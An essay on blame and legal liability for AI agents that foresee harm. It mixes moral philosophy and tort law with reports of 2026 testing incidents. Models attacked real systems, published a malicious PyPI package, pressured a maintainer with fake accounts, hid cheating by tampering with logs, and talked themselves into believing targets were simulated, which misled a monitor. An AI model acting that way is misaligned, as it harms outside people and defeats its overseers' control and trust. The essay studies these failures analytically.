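Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug without reading its warnings. According to the warnings, the drug can kill people with a certain heart condition. The patient has that condition and dies. The doctor honestly believed the drug was safe.

Michael Zimmerman argued in *Moral Responsibility and Ignorance* (1997) that a person in this position is to blame only if he is to blame for his ignorance. Nobody can choose what to believe, so that blame has to come from something he did earlier, such as leaving the warnings unread. If the doctor saw nothing wrong with that earlier choice, he was acting in ignorance then too, and the same question arises again. He is to blame only if we can trace his ignorance back to something he did while believing it was wrong. Gideon Rosen accepted this reasoning in *Skepticism about Moral Responsibility* (2004), but argued that we can seldom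 tell whether people acted against their own better judgment or had first talked themselves into thinking it was all right. He concluded that we should hardly ever be confident that anyone is to blame.

George Sher disagrees in *Who Knew?* (2009). In one of his cases, a woman leaves her dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school. A muddle at the school delays her, she forgets the dog, and she returns to find it unconscious. She never decided to take a risk. Sher considers her blameworthy anyway, because someone in her position should have remembered and because the lapse came from her own character and habits of attention. Most people probably judge carelessness in roughly this way. One clear advantage of Zimmerman's view is that it does not make people blameworthy for failing to act on a thought they did not have.

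The two views differ sharply on AI agents. An agent usually has no history before its task except its training, so Zimmerman's search backwards soon leads to the people who trained and deployed it. On Sher's view, the search could stop at the agent if its ignorance came from a settled disposition, such as a habit of explaining away unwelcome evidence. A critic would object that the disposition also came from training. Sher could reply that we blame the woman even though her character came from her upbringing.

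### Children and experts

Negligence law settled this question for ordinary adults long ago, in a way Sher would recognize. In *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), an English farmer built a haystack near a neighbor's cottages. When repeatedly warned that it could catch fire, he said he would chance it. The haystack burned, along with the cottages. His lawyers argued that he had used his best judgment and should not suffer for lacking better judgment, but the court judged him by what a person of ordinary prudence would have done.

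American courts are more lenient with children, comparing a child with a reasonably careful child of the same age, intelligence and experience. Under the Restatement (Third), a child younger than five cannot be negligent. But courts apply the adult standard when a child does something dangerous that normally only adults do. In *Robinson v. Lindsay* (1979), Washington's Supreme Court applied it to a 13-year-old who was driving a snowmobile when a girl lost the full use of her thumb in an accident.

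People with special knowledge have to use it. An electrician who smells burning insulation at a friend's house must act on what he knows about wiring, even if a guest without that knowledge would react differently. Surgeons and other professionals are held to the standard of their profession.

The reasons for judging children leniently don't carry over to AI agents, even though agents are also new to the world and have uneven judgment. Children have to learn by doing things, and strangers can take extra care when they see a child coming but often can't tell that an agent is behind an email or a login. The snowmobile exception also fits agents rather well, because an agent that deletes databases or breaks into networks is doing work that people entrust only to trained adults.

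The expert standard looks more suitable, but it assumes that people learn a skill and its proper use together, which may not be true of agents. A locksmith learns how to open locks at about the same time as he learns whose locks he may open. A model could be superb at writing attack code but poor at recognizing whose machine the code will run on. Researchers therefore have to measure how much a given agent can foresee, because its other skills are a poor guide.

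### A formula for blameworthiness

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, turn some of these intuitions into a number between 0 and 1. They begin with a set of causal models, each describing a way the world might work, and give each a probability. From these they can calculate the chance that an act *a* leads to a particular bad outcome, P(*a*), and the chance that some alternative *a′* leads to it, P(*a′*). The first ingredient is how much the act raised the chance of the harm:

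δ = max(0, P(*a*) − P(*a′*))

They then discount this if the alternative would have cost more. Cost, written *c*, can include money, time, effort or danger. It matters because we don't usually blame people for refusing to give up their own lives to save someone else. The degree of blameworthiness relative to the alternative is:

db = δ × (N − max(*c*(*a′*) − *c*(*a*), 0)) / N

N sets the scale for cost and must be larger than the cost of any available act. The larger N is, the less weight cost carries as an excuse, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the choice of N is somewhat subjective. An agent's overall degree of blameworthiness for the outcome is the highest value of db across all its alternatives.

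An agent might need to free up storage and find a volume, a kind of virtual disk, that looks unused. It estimates a 0.30 chance that deleting the volume would destroy live data. Asking the owner first would cut the risk to 0.01 rather than zero, because the owner could also be mistaken. The delay counts as 5 units against asking, and N is 100. If the agent deletes the volume without asking and destroys live data, its blameworthiness relative to asking is 0.29 × 0.95, or about 0.28. If the owner were asleep and a failing system needed the space at once, the delay might count as 60 units, and blameworthiness would fall to about 0.12.

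Suppose the agent had wrongly put the chance of destroying live data at 0.02. Using its own estimate, the result is 0.01 × 0.95, or roughly 0.01, for the same act and the same loss. An agent with poor judgment would therefore receive very little blame, as the farmer hoped to. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner avoid this by letting whoever applies the formula choose the probabilities. In their example of the doctor with the unread warnings, they would use what he would have believed had he read them. They would also reject a drunk driver's own opinion of the risk. If records that the agent could have checked showed that the volume was probably in use, the probability returns to 0.30 and the result to 0.28.

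If the agent never considered the question, the formula has no estimate to use. Treating the missing estimate as zero would excuse every agent that didn't consider it, so here too the formula must use the estimate the agent should have had. That estimate can't be derived mathematically. It could be what a careful engineer would have believed or what the same model would have answered if asked, and the two might differ widely.

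The formula also leaves out severity, which would need its own scale. Deleting someone's vacation photos and deleting a hospital's records both score 0.28 if the probabilities and costs are the same. The formula can also give a low score to every member of a group that causes harm together. In the paper's example, many fishermen overfish and the stock collapses, but each can justifiably say that the others would have ruined it anyway, so each gets a low score. Several agents working on one attack could score low for the same reason. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest assessing the group as if it were a single agent, but leave open how to divide the blame among its members.

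### Two sets of incidents

Putting numbers into such a formula requires evidence of what agents predict. The best evidence comes from security tests that went wrong in 2026, because researchers could review the records and rerun parts of them.

In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and in one run the model submitted malicious code to a real, unrelated software project, created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants into helping. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real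 people and organizations. AISI's researchers were at first unsure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action", as quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

The other incidents happened in Anthropic's own evaluations, which the company examined in a September 2026 assessment. In four of them, Claude models attacked outside systems during exercises built by an outside partner. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic was most worried by a run in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and one leaked a password or similar credential, which the model used to get into a security company's live database.

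Foresight in these cases could mean that the agent can predict a harm when asked, that it thinks of the harm unprompted, or that the prediction changes what it does. These often did not occur together in the agents, although people tend to assume that they do.

### Predicting harm when asked

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's follow-up study. On long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary so that the model can keep going. The researchers stopped the July run just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, and edited the summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either asked the model about the situation or let it continue while another program simulated the internet. With about four edits to the summary, Mythos 5 answered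 more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope.

Anthropic tested more directly whether Mythos 5 could recognize a real system. It showed each tool result from the PyPI run, without any context, to a fresh copy of the model. The copies judged 79% of these results to be signs of a real system, so the model plainly could tell that it was probably on the real internet.

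This kind of test suggests that a court, or anyone else, could decide what an agent should have believed by giving a fresh copy the same evidence and using its judgment. This would be fairer than comparing the agent to an imaginary perfect engineer, because it requires only what the model itself could do. But the fresh copy only has to answer the question, while the original had a long task to finish and no one pointing out the evidence that mattered.

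The answers also depended heavily on when and how the researchers asked. Anthropic paused the PyPI run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Just after the model had committed to uploading the package, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of answers. By the time it published the package, the figure was close to zero, although it had since seen more evidence that the environment was real. In a separate test, describing the question as a private note that the model's operators would not read raised the rate of acknowledgment from 13% to 27%. Järviniemi and colleagues' results also changed somewhat with the question. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, the clear gap between answers and behavior remained in just three models.

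Another of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.7, had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. In 89% of answers, it said that the company was real, but in 75% it also said that it had authorization. The model needed prompting to reach the right conclusion. When researchers asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted.

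### Thinking of harm unprompted

During the actual PyPI run, Mythos 5 clearly described incoming evidence as a sign of the real internet in only three places, about 1% of its actions. In its reasoning, it treated 72% of the results as part of a simulation and did not address whether the rest were real. Fresh copies of the model had judged 79% of the same results to be real, and this gap is the largest in the data.

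In one of those three places, the model wrote that the bot protection on PyPI's registration page "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step it reasoned that uploading to the real PyPI would be a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they install, and would not be okay. Then it decided that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated, and continued. This clearly illustrates Rosen's problem of how to tell someone who acts against their better judgment from someone who has talked themselves out of it, since even a written record of the model's reasoning doesn't settle which happened here.

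AISI examined several models in replays where they went on to attack. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of these runs included explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Many of the others showed no sign that the model had considered such harm. Opus 4.7 questioned whose system it was attacking, or whether it had permission, in only 1.5% of the runs that Anthropic repeated.

An agent can consider a danger and still misjudge it. An internal research model at Anthropic lost contact with its assigned target and spent roughly 50,000 tokens (fragments of text) working out whether the internet it could reach was real. It wrongly decided that it was inside a replica. A separate copy of the model, shown the same evidence one piece at a time, judged that 66% of it pointed to the real internet, compared with 31% in the original reasoning. When Anthropic replayed the deliberation, the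 model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

Agents in more ordinary settings also overlook consequences. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave six agents email accounts, persistent memory and the ability to run commands on their own virtual machines. Twenty researchers spent two weeks talking to them and trying to make them fail. One agent was trying to keep some information confidential but had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its own email client and never properly checked whether the information was gone. In other cases, agents reported that they had deleted confidential data that was still accessible.

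In the email case, the agent failed to foresee two quite simple things, that it would lose its email and that the secret might survive anyway. Shapira and colleagues argue that their agents lacked the self-knowledge to recognize reliably when a task was beyond them or when they should defer to their owner. They place the agents at level 2 on an autonomy scale from 0 to 5. An agent at level 3 would notice that a task was beyond it and hand over control. The agents could have asked, since they constantly asked people for instructions, even when told to work on their own. But they seem to have asked because they did not know what to do next, rather than because the next step might do damage.

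In this exploratory study, the researchers looked for failures and chose eleven cases to report, so the cases don't show how often agents miss such consequences. They also document unsuccessful attempts to cause failures, including one in which an agent refused to help forge an email.

### Acting on a prediction

In AISI's tests of Mythos 5, Järviniemi and colleagues made 16 edits indicating that the target was real and unconnected with the exercise. The added facts changed the model's answers, but it attacked in every sample, as it had with no edits. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

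Mythos 5 was the worst case, but six of the seven models in this experiment frequently continued attacks in circumstances where, if asked, they said that real people would be harmed. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, whose reasoning more often mentioned that it might be in an alignment test.

Anthropic found much the same in the PyPI case. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, stronger evidence that the situation was real raised the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs either way. An edit stating outright that the machine it was contacting was live on the public internet stopped the original plan completely, but in 22% of those runs the model still looked for a simulated place to upload the package.

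One explanation is that Mythos 5 tends to finish what it has already started. It stopped at once 90% of the time when a reminder to stay within the exercise was the last thing it read, but stopped 40% of the time when the same reminder came three turns earlier. AISI's replays also began with the attack nearly under way, so they may partly have measured this tendency. That makes the behavior easier to understand but hardly excuses it, because a person who notices the danger halfway through is still supposed to stop.

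The agents responded more reliably to permission than to the prospect of harm. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69% of repeated runs, and further proof that the company was real made almost no difference. A banner stating that access was not permitted cut the figure to 23%, with nearly all remaining activity limited to reading, and an explicit ban from the operator cut it to zero. The 22 samples in which "DO NOT ATTACK" worked fit the same pattern. These models could predict harm and obey rules, but predicting harm did not restrain them the way a rule did. An agent that fails in this way is dangerous mainly in situations for which nobody wrote a rule, which is where people most need it to use foresight.

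Good behavior is not always evidence of foresight either, because an agent may hold back only when something practical stops it, such as being unable to get an email account. In a larger AISI study, eight models worked through 100 simulated hacking scenarios that gave them a chance to attack outsiders. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, several others in less than 10%, and GPT-5.5 in none. When GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5 held back, they mostly reasoned that practical obstacles stood in the way. Claude Opus 5, which attacked in 1% of samples, usually reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope.

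The newer Claude models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, possibly because they have become better at acting on what they predict. They were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested for alignment, which could also explain the difference. AISI could not tell which explanation was right.

### Whether a prediction is enough

Someone could accept all these findings and still deny that any agent foresaw anything. A tide table predicts when a beach will flood, but nobody would say that it foresees a drowning. On this view, foresight requires understanding what the harm would mean to the victim and being able to weigh it when deciding what to do. Mythos 5's answers to direct questions may have had very little to do with what drove its actions. AISI suggests that training in good behavior may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. If so, the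 warning and the attack could be separately trained behaviors that don't come from a single belief.

The contradictions in the model's answers support this doubt. When Mythos 5 conceded some chance of real harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of cases it withdrew the concession and insisted that everything was simulated, and in 7% it stopped or scaled back. In one exchange it gave a 5% chance that its target was real, then lowered this to between 1% and 2%, or less, when challenged, though it had learned nothing new about the target. If the harm would occur only with a real target, and stopping carried no risk of that harm, the agent's blameworthiness based on these estimates would fall from at most 0.05 to at most 0.02.

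Such predictions arguably count as foresight because the law does not require a person to care about a harm in order to foresee it. A driver who knows that he may hit someone and is indifferent has still foreseen the harm, and his indifference makes his conduct worse. The objection that the models lacked understanding is harder to answer, but they did more than produce a number. They connected an upload to the people who would install the package, and recognized that the upload would be wrong if those people were real. They could also have used the prediction, because they were choosing the next step.

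Much of this disagreement disappears if we distinguish what an agent could foresee from what it did foresee. Negligence depends on what a defendant should have anticipated, so if the agent correctly answers a fair question about the harm, that is good evidence it could have predicted it, whatever its internal process. Only the claim that it did foresee the harm requires evidence that the prediction was present when it acted. Neither claim requires that the agent cared about the harm, though concern matters for blame. Shapira and colleagues similarly use words such as "believed" only for observable behavior and self-reports, and reserve responsibility for people and institutions. Who should pay when an agent could have foreseen a harm is a separate question.

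Researchers can return a model to the moment before it acted, with no knowledge of the outcome, and question it many times. No court can do this with a human defendant, who can only look back, and hindsight makes most accidents seem more predictable than they were. Researchers can do this only as long as someone keeps the model and the full record of the run.

### Written reasoning as evidence

The easiest way to find out what an agent foresaw is to read the reasoning it wrote as it worked. Anthropic did this in July 2026 and reported that its models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September, Anthropic had come to think that the models' reasoning was biased toward that conclusion, and regretted treating their statements as enough to show what they believed.

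A model's written claim that its surroundings are simulated needs careful reading, because models do not write down everything that influences them. Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words, and in 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 wrote that its surroundings were simulated, the translation contained a signal that they were real. The tools can invent things, and Anthropic treats this result as weak evidence. The pattern in Mythos 5's excuses is more persuasive. AISI listed 15 kinds of plainly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real, and all the invalid arguments it found favored a simulated maintainer, the conclusion that allowed the task to continue. In one, Mythos 5 inferred from a file of instructions for AI coding assistants that the maintainer was an AI agent, though human programmers who use such assistants also keep these files.

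Such reasoning can also mislead other AI systems. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, a language model, flagged about 1% of the actions in the PyPI run when it could read Mythos 5's reasoning and about half when it could not.

The written record is still useful. Järviniemi and colleagues list their dependence on it as a limitation of their study, but add that they could not have understood the incident without it. A sensible approach would be to give an agent's admissions more weight than its excuses, as lawyers do with a defendant's statements. If an agent writes that it may be attacking real people and then carries on, as some of OpenAI's did in the Hugging Face incident, the note is fairly good evidence that the possibility figured in its reasoning. A note claiming that nobody real is involved shows only that the agent produced a justification. Even admissions need some caution, since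 models may add warnings out of habit.

Replays can test an agent's excuse without relying on its honesty. If a model attacks because it thinks the target is fake, convincing evidence that the target is real should stop it. Such evidence mostly didn't stop Mythos 5, which counts against the excuse more than any reading of its reasoning could. The excuse holds up better for the internal research model. It backed off in every replay where Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that the target was real, and never when the statement was that everything was simulated. Anthropic puts more trust in written reasoning and follow-up answers because researchers have more experience interpreting them. That preference is understandable in general, but odd for a model whose answers contradicted each other.

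Replays work only if the model believes the replay is real. In the larger AISI study, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so AISI left it out of the replay of the July incident. If later models are equally hard to fool, investigators may have to rely on whatever the agent wrote down at the time.

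## Making companies answer for what their agents foresaw

Proving that an agent foresaw the harm it was about to do may not be enough to make anyone liable. The victim cannot sue the agent, and the company behind it can often truthfully say that none of its staff knew. That is only a limited defense in a negligence case, because a company is liable for what it should have known. But many torts and crimes, including breaking into computers, require intent or knowledge.

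### The intent problem

Many American criminal codes distinguish four states of mind. People act purposely if they want a result, and knowingly if they are practically certain it will follow. They are reckless if they are aware of a serious and unjustified risk and take it anyway, and negligent if they should have been aware of such a risk but weren't. Some torts also depend on the defendant's state of mind. Fraud, for example, generally requires a knowing or reckless falsehood.

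Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee on September 30, 2026 that the long reports on OpenAI's agents would "read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt" if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). Prosecutors could charge an employee who broke into Hugging Face, but they cannot substitute an employee for the agent. Only the software understood the break-in as it happened, and nobody at OpenAI had asked for it.

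Ohm thought negligence, product liability and consumer protection law might still apply to OpenAI, according to Liu (2026) in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. He wanted Congress to act anyway, because the alternative was "a lot of confusing case law". One of his proposals, reported by LaCasse in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, would let people sue developers and deployers under the federal hacking statute when an agent carries out a cyberattack. He also proposed strict liability for the most serious physical harms, based on the severity of the harm, regardless of anyone's state of mind.

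The hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, lets victims of a violation sue for the cost of investigating and repairing the damage, a purely financial loss that plaintiffs often cannot recover in negligence. The statute would therefore suit Hugging Face if it could prove a violation. But a prosecutor must show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized, and a civil plaintiff must also prove that someone violated the statute. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not bring a charge under the present law. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, likewise writes that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in.

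In *AI Gone Rogue*, the lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) suggest a way around this, a clause that covers anyone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and "recklessly causes damage". In their view, a company may have been reckless if it turned off safeguards on a model built to exploit software and left it some path to the internet. But under this clause, recklessness is enough only for the damage. The access must still be intentional, and the machines OpenAI meant its models to break into were test machines.

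The cases that Cohen and colleagues cite don't close this gap. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a court upheld the conviction of a graduate student whose self-copying program had spread through university and military computers and done far more damage than he expected, but he had designed it to enter other people's computers. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), the carmaker had deliberately sent out the software update that allegedly caused the damage. These cases would help against someone who sends an agent out to hack and loses control of it, but much less against someone who believed the agent was locked in.

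Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who works on AI governance, told Johnson that only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it didn't know what its agents might do. Similarly, the old common-law rule made dog owners strictly liable for a bite if they knew the dog was vicious, often because it had bitten someone before. Kajunju's argument is good for showing that a company was reckless but weak for showing that it caused harm knowingly. A carmaker is practically certain that some of its cars will kill people, but nobody thinks it kills them knowingly. Ryan Calo, the law professor who doubts that courts will extend strict liability to agents, also doubts a criminal case would succeed. The University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab quotes him as saying that a defendant would at least have to be reckless, though proving that someone could have anticipated such an incident "shouldn't be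 so hard now that it's begun to happen".

Lawyers and legislators have proposed several ways to fill the gap, and an invented case helps to compare them. A freight company uses an agent to book unloading slots at a port. Every slot on Friday is taken, so the agent guesses a password to the port's booking system, cancels a rival's slot and takes it. The rival's refrigerated cargo waits two days in the heat and spoils, costing the rival $200,000. Before canceling the slot, the agent wrote that it had no permission to do this and that the cargo would probably spoil. Nobody at the freight company or the developer reads the note until the rival sues.

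### Treating the agent like an employee

Vicarious liability is the most familiar solution. A court would have to find that the agent's relation to the freight company was like an employee's, that the agent committed a wrong with whatever state of mind that wrong requires, and that it acted within the scope of its employment.

One obstacle to comparing AI agents to employees is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, published in 2006, which describes computer programs as "instrumentalities" of the people who use them, so that a program can't be an agent in the legal sense. It was written long before programs could plan a week's work, and a court could depart from it. Another obstacle is that a court could compare AI agents to independent contractors instead. Companies are generally not liable for the wrongs of independent contractors, largely because they don't control how contractors do the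 work. The less a company supervises its AI agent, the more the agent resembles a contractor. A company should not be able to reduce its liability by supervising less, so courts would need to hold that an AI agent never counts as a contractor of the company that runs it.

An employer stops being liable when an employee strays too far from the job, a limit called the scope of employment. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus* (1862), a bus driver blocked a rival's bus and caused a crash, although his employer had expressly forbidden drivers to do this. The employer was still liable because he was doing his job, however badly. By contrast, the UK Supreme Court held in 2020 that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not liable when an employee with a grudge published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues, because he was trying to hurt the company.

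The port case closely resembles the bus case. The agent's job was to get a slot, and it got one. An instruction never to use another company's password would not have protected the freight company from liability, though it might have prevented the harm.

The Hugging Face incident is harder to classify. Chris Painter, who runs the testing organization METR, told the senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, of which roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. The agents also spent days hiding their cheating, partly by trying to interfere with logs. They were pursuing the goal OpenAI had set, as the bus driver was, but they were also deceiving OpenAI and spoiling its test. An American case, *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), offers a better way to decide. A drunken sailor returning to his ship opened some valves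 on the drydock and partly sank it. He wasn't serving any Coast Guard purpose, but the government had to pay because accidents caused by sailors coming and going were a characteristic risk of keeping a crewed ship there. Attacking the wrong target is just as characteristic a risk of running thousands of hacking agents.

Courts also usually impute to a company what its employees know about matters within their job. On that basis, the freight company knew on Friday that the cargo would probably spoil, even though no human on its staff did. Courts make an exception for employees who turn against the company and act only for themselves or an outsider, since nobody expects an embezzler to report the theft. OpenAI could invoke this exception because its agents hid things from it. I would be surprised if that worked, since the agents were pursuing a score that OpenAI had told them to pursue.

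### Judging agents by objective standards

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that AI programs don't have intentions as humans do, so a law that depends on intention could shield everyone who uses them from liability. They say courts should instead hold the programs to objective standards of behavior, and hold the people and companies behind them to a duty to reduce the risk.

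Such standards can ascribe an intention, presuming that an actor intends the reasonably foreseeable consequences of what it does, or they can disregard state of mind and require reasonable care or impose strict liability. Ayres and Balkin defend this partly on the ground that the reasons for requiring intent don't apply to programs. American libel law, for instance, requires public figures to show that the speaker knew a statement was false or was reckless about it, because people might otherwise be afraid to discuss public issues. A program has no such fear and no liberty to protect. They would therefore treat a chatbot that accuses a real person of an invented crime more like a defective product than like a careless journalist.

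The form a court chose would matter a good deal in the port case. If the court ascribed an intention, it would ask only whether spoiled cargo was a foreseeable result of canceling the slot. The spoilage was plainly foreseeable, so the freight company would be liable for a deliberate wrong. If the court required reasonable care, it would look at the precautions, and a company that had limited the agent to its own login might win.

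The evidence that some models can predict harm, and sometimes write down their predictions, makes the premise about intentions less secure than it was in 2024. But the proposal doesn't depend on that premise, because an objective standard works whether or not the agent has a mind. The proposal's main limit is in criminal law, where prosecutors have to prove intent. For that reason, the US Supreme Court held in *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979) that a judge may not tell jurors that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their acts. Ascribed intention is therefore much better suited to establishing civil liability than criminal guilt.

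### Asking what a human would have owed

A 2025 Rhode Island bill, Senate Bill 358, would hold developers liable more directly. A developer would be liable for an injury to someone who wasn't using its model if the model's conduct would have been negligence, an intentional tort or a crime had an adult human done it. This would apply only if the user neither intended the harm nor had reason to foresee it. The developer could not avoid liability by showing that it had taken care. Gabriel Weil, the legal scholar who favors a broad view of foreseeability, has championed the bill. The legislature did not pass it that year, and Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, still argues that existing law is inadequate.

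In the port case, the court would imagine a clerk who guessed the password and canceled the booking. No clerk does that by accident, so the court would infer intent from the conduct, much as juries do with real defendants, and the developer would pay. The agent's note would only confirm that intent.

Comparing an agent with a human gets harder as agents become less like clerks. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* objects that agents can do things a human would find very hard, which leaves judges and jurors with little to compare. Hugging Face recorded about 17,000 actions by hundreds of agents in under two days. One human could not have done this, and if the court imagined several hundred humans, it would have to decide what each of them knew. LawAI would prefer to give agents legal duties of their own, so that a court could find that an agent broke the law without imagining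 a human in its place. The agent's breach would also provide the underlying wrong that vicarious liability requires. Giving agents duties would not settle what state of mind an agent must have.

*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a 2026 forum post, goes further than the Rhode Island bill. Under its proposal, anyone who deploys a model would be civilly and criminally liable for its actions as if they had acted themselves. OpenAI, for example, would be treated as having hacked Hugging Face, and someone running an open model at home would be responsible for whatever it did. Where a crime requires intent, the court would look for it in the AI, even if no human had any.

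Readers of the post accepted the proposal's civil half much more easily than its criminal half. One said that dog owners should pay for a bite victim's stitches, but that it would be absurd to treat them as if they had bitten someone on purpose. The reply was that an AI is more like an employee than a dog. Another reader answered that prosecutors rarely charge a company over a single act by a junior employee, so the analogy supports less than the proposal claims. The first reader's argument is stronger. Compensation only requires a reason to put the loss on the company, while convicting the company also means declaring that it did something wrong, and an agent's state of mind is poor evidence of that.

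The label "no-fault" is also misleading. The proposal ignores the company's fault, but for crimes of intent it makes everything depend on the agent's.

### Blaming the people for their own recklessness

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, would base liability on what the humans did rather than on the agent's state of mind. As Hawley described the plan in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), AI companies would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment, and criminal penalties for hacking would clearly apply to both. A developer designs recklessly if it knows its agent tends to break into systems and releases it without adequate restraints. Giving a well-made agent stolen passwords and telling it to get results is an example of reckless deployment.

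The Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) summarizes the AI Agent Accountability Act as an amendment to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, which is lower than recklessness and unusually low for a crime that might send executives to prison. Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking. On that wording, operators would have more protection than developers.

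In the port case, the freight company would probably escape liability because it had no idea what the agent would do. The developer might be liable, because any developer of a capable agent should know by now that the agent can guess passwords. The dispute would be about whether the safeguards were reasonable. However, the present statute excludes civil suits over negligent software design, and a developer would certainly rely on that exclusion unless the amendment removed it.

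A true recklessness standard would be harder to meet because it requires awareness of the risk. Hawley has called OpenAI's test and its response to the incident "reckless", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. One OpenAI team had noticed rule-breaking in May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand it. Some American courts have added together what different employees knew, most famously in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), though judges have been wary of combining employees' states of mind to establish guilty intent.

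Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to relax a safeguard, along with the risk assessment and the names of those who approved it. They consider this a good defense against a charge of recklessness. The same record can also prove that the company knew the risk, so it protects only those whose decision was sensible, which seems desirable.

If liability depends on what operators knew, they can escape it by avoiding finding out. A reader of the no-fault proposal imagined a model that attacks its operator's enemies whenever it predicts that the operator won't be liable. People who had heard rumors of this would run the model and take care not to look closely. Another reader replied, correctly, that such an operator would already be negligent, but under the Hawley and Murphy bill as summarized, an operator's negligence would not be enough to make it liable.

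Hawley announced the legislation in an October 1 press release carried by Targeted News Service. Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the senators had introduced it, while LaCasse described only plans to introduce it. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the senators will have to start again. Most of Hawley's Republican colleagues on the subcommittee were more worried about falling behind China.

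Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill called the CLAIM Act on October 7. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers whose agents cause harm, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The bill is meant for people like the port's customers, since the rival had no contract with the developer or the freight company.

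### Making the agent a legal person

The most radical solution is to make the agent a legal person that victims can sue. Companies already have this status, and some countries extend it to rivers and deities, so the agent wouldn't have to be conscious or alive. It would need assets, perhaps a fund that its owner pays into or a share of its earnings. If a court found that the agent had committed the wrong, the victim would collect from those assets.

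The European Parliament asked in 2017 for a study of "electronic persons" that could pay for damage they caused, but by 2020 it opposed legal personality for AI. Idaho and Utah have since passed laws denying it. The main reason for caution is that people could use artificial persons to shield themselves from liability, as Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in *Of, For, and By the People* (2017). If the port agent has $10,000 in its account and is the only party liable, the rival loses $190,000 and the freight company keeps its slot. If the freight company remains liable for the rest, the rival can recover its full loss, but the agent's personhood adds little that a compulsory fund or insurance policy would not.

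It is also unclear who or what the legal person would be. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, many of them presumably copies of one model, and they existed only for the length of a test. A court could treat each copy, the model, or the whole group as a person, but it is not obvious that any of these would be entitled to a bank account.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, 2024) argues that AI systems able to own property and make contracts would have something to lose from conflict with humans. This might matter for future systems with lasting goals of their own. In the port case, these rights would not help the rival unless the booking agent cared how much money it had, and a developer that could train it to care about money could probably train it to leave other people's bookings alone.

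### Whether foresight should raise or lower liability

The agent's note would be the most important document in the port case. The rival's lawyer would say that the harm was easy to avoid, because the prediction was already written in plain English and someone only had to read it and stop the agent. The company's lawyer would say that the agent understood what it was doing and chose to do it anyway. If that choice broke the causal chain, the agent's foresight would make the company less responsible. An article in Just Security describes the same ambiguity in criminal law, where generative AI blurs the line between a tool and an independent actor.

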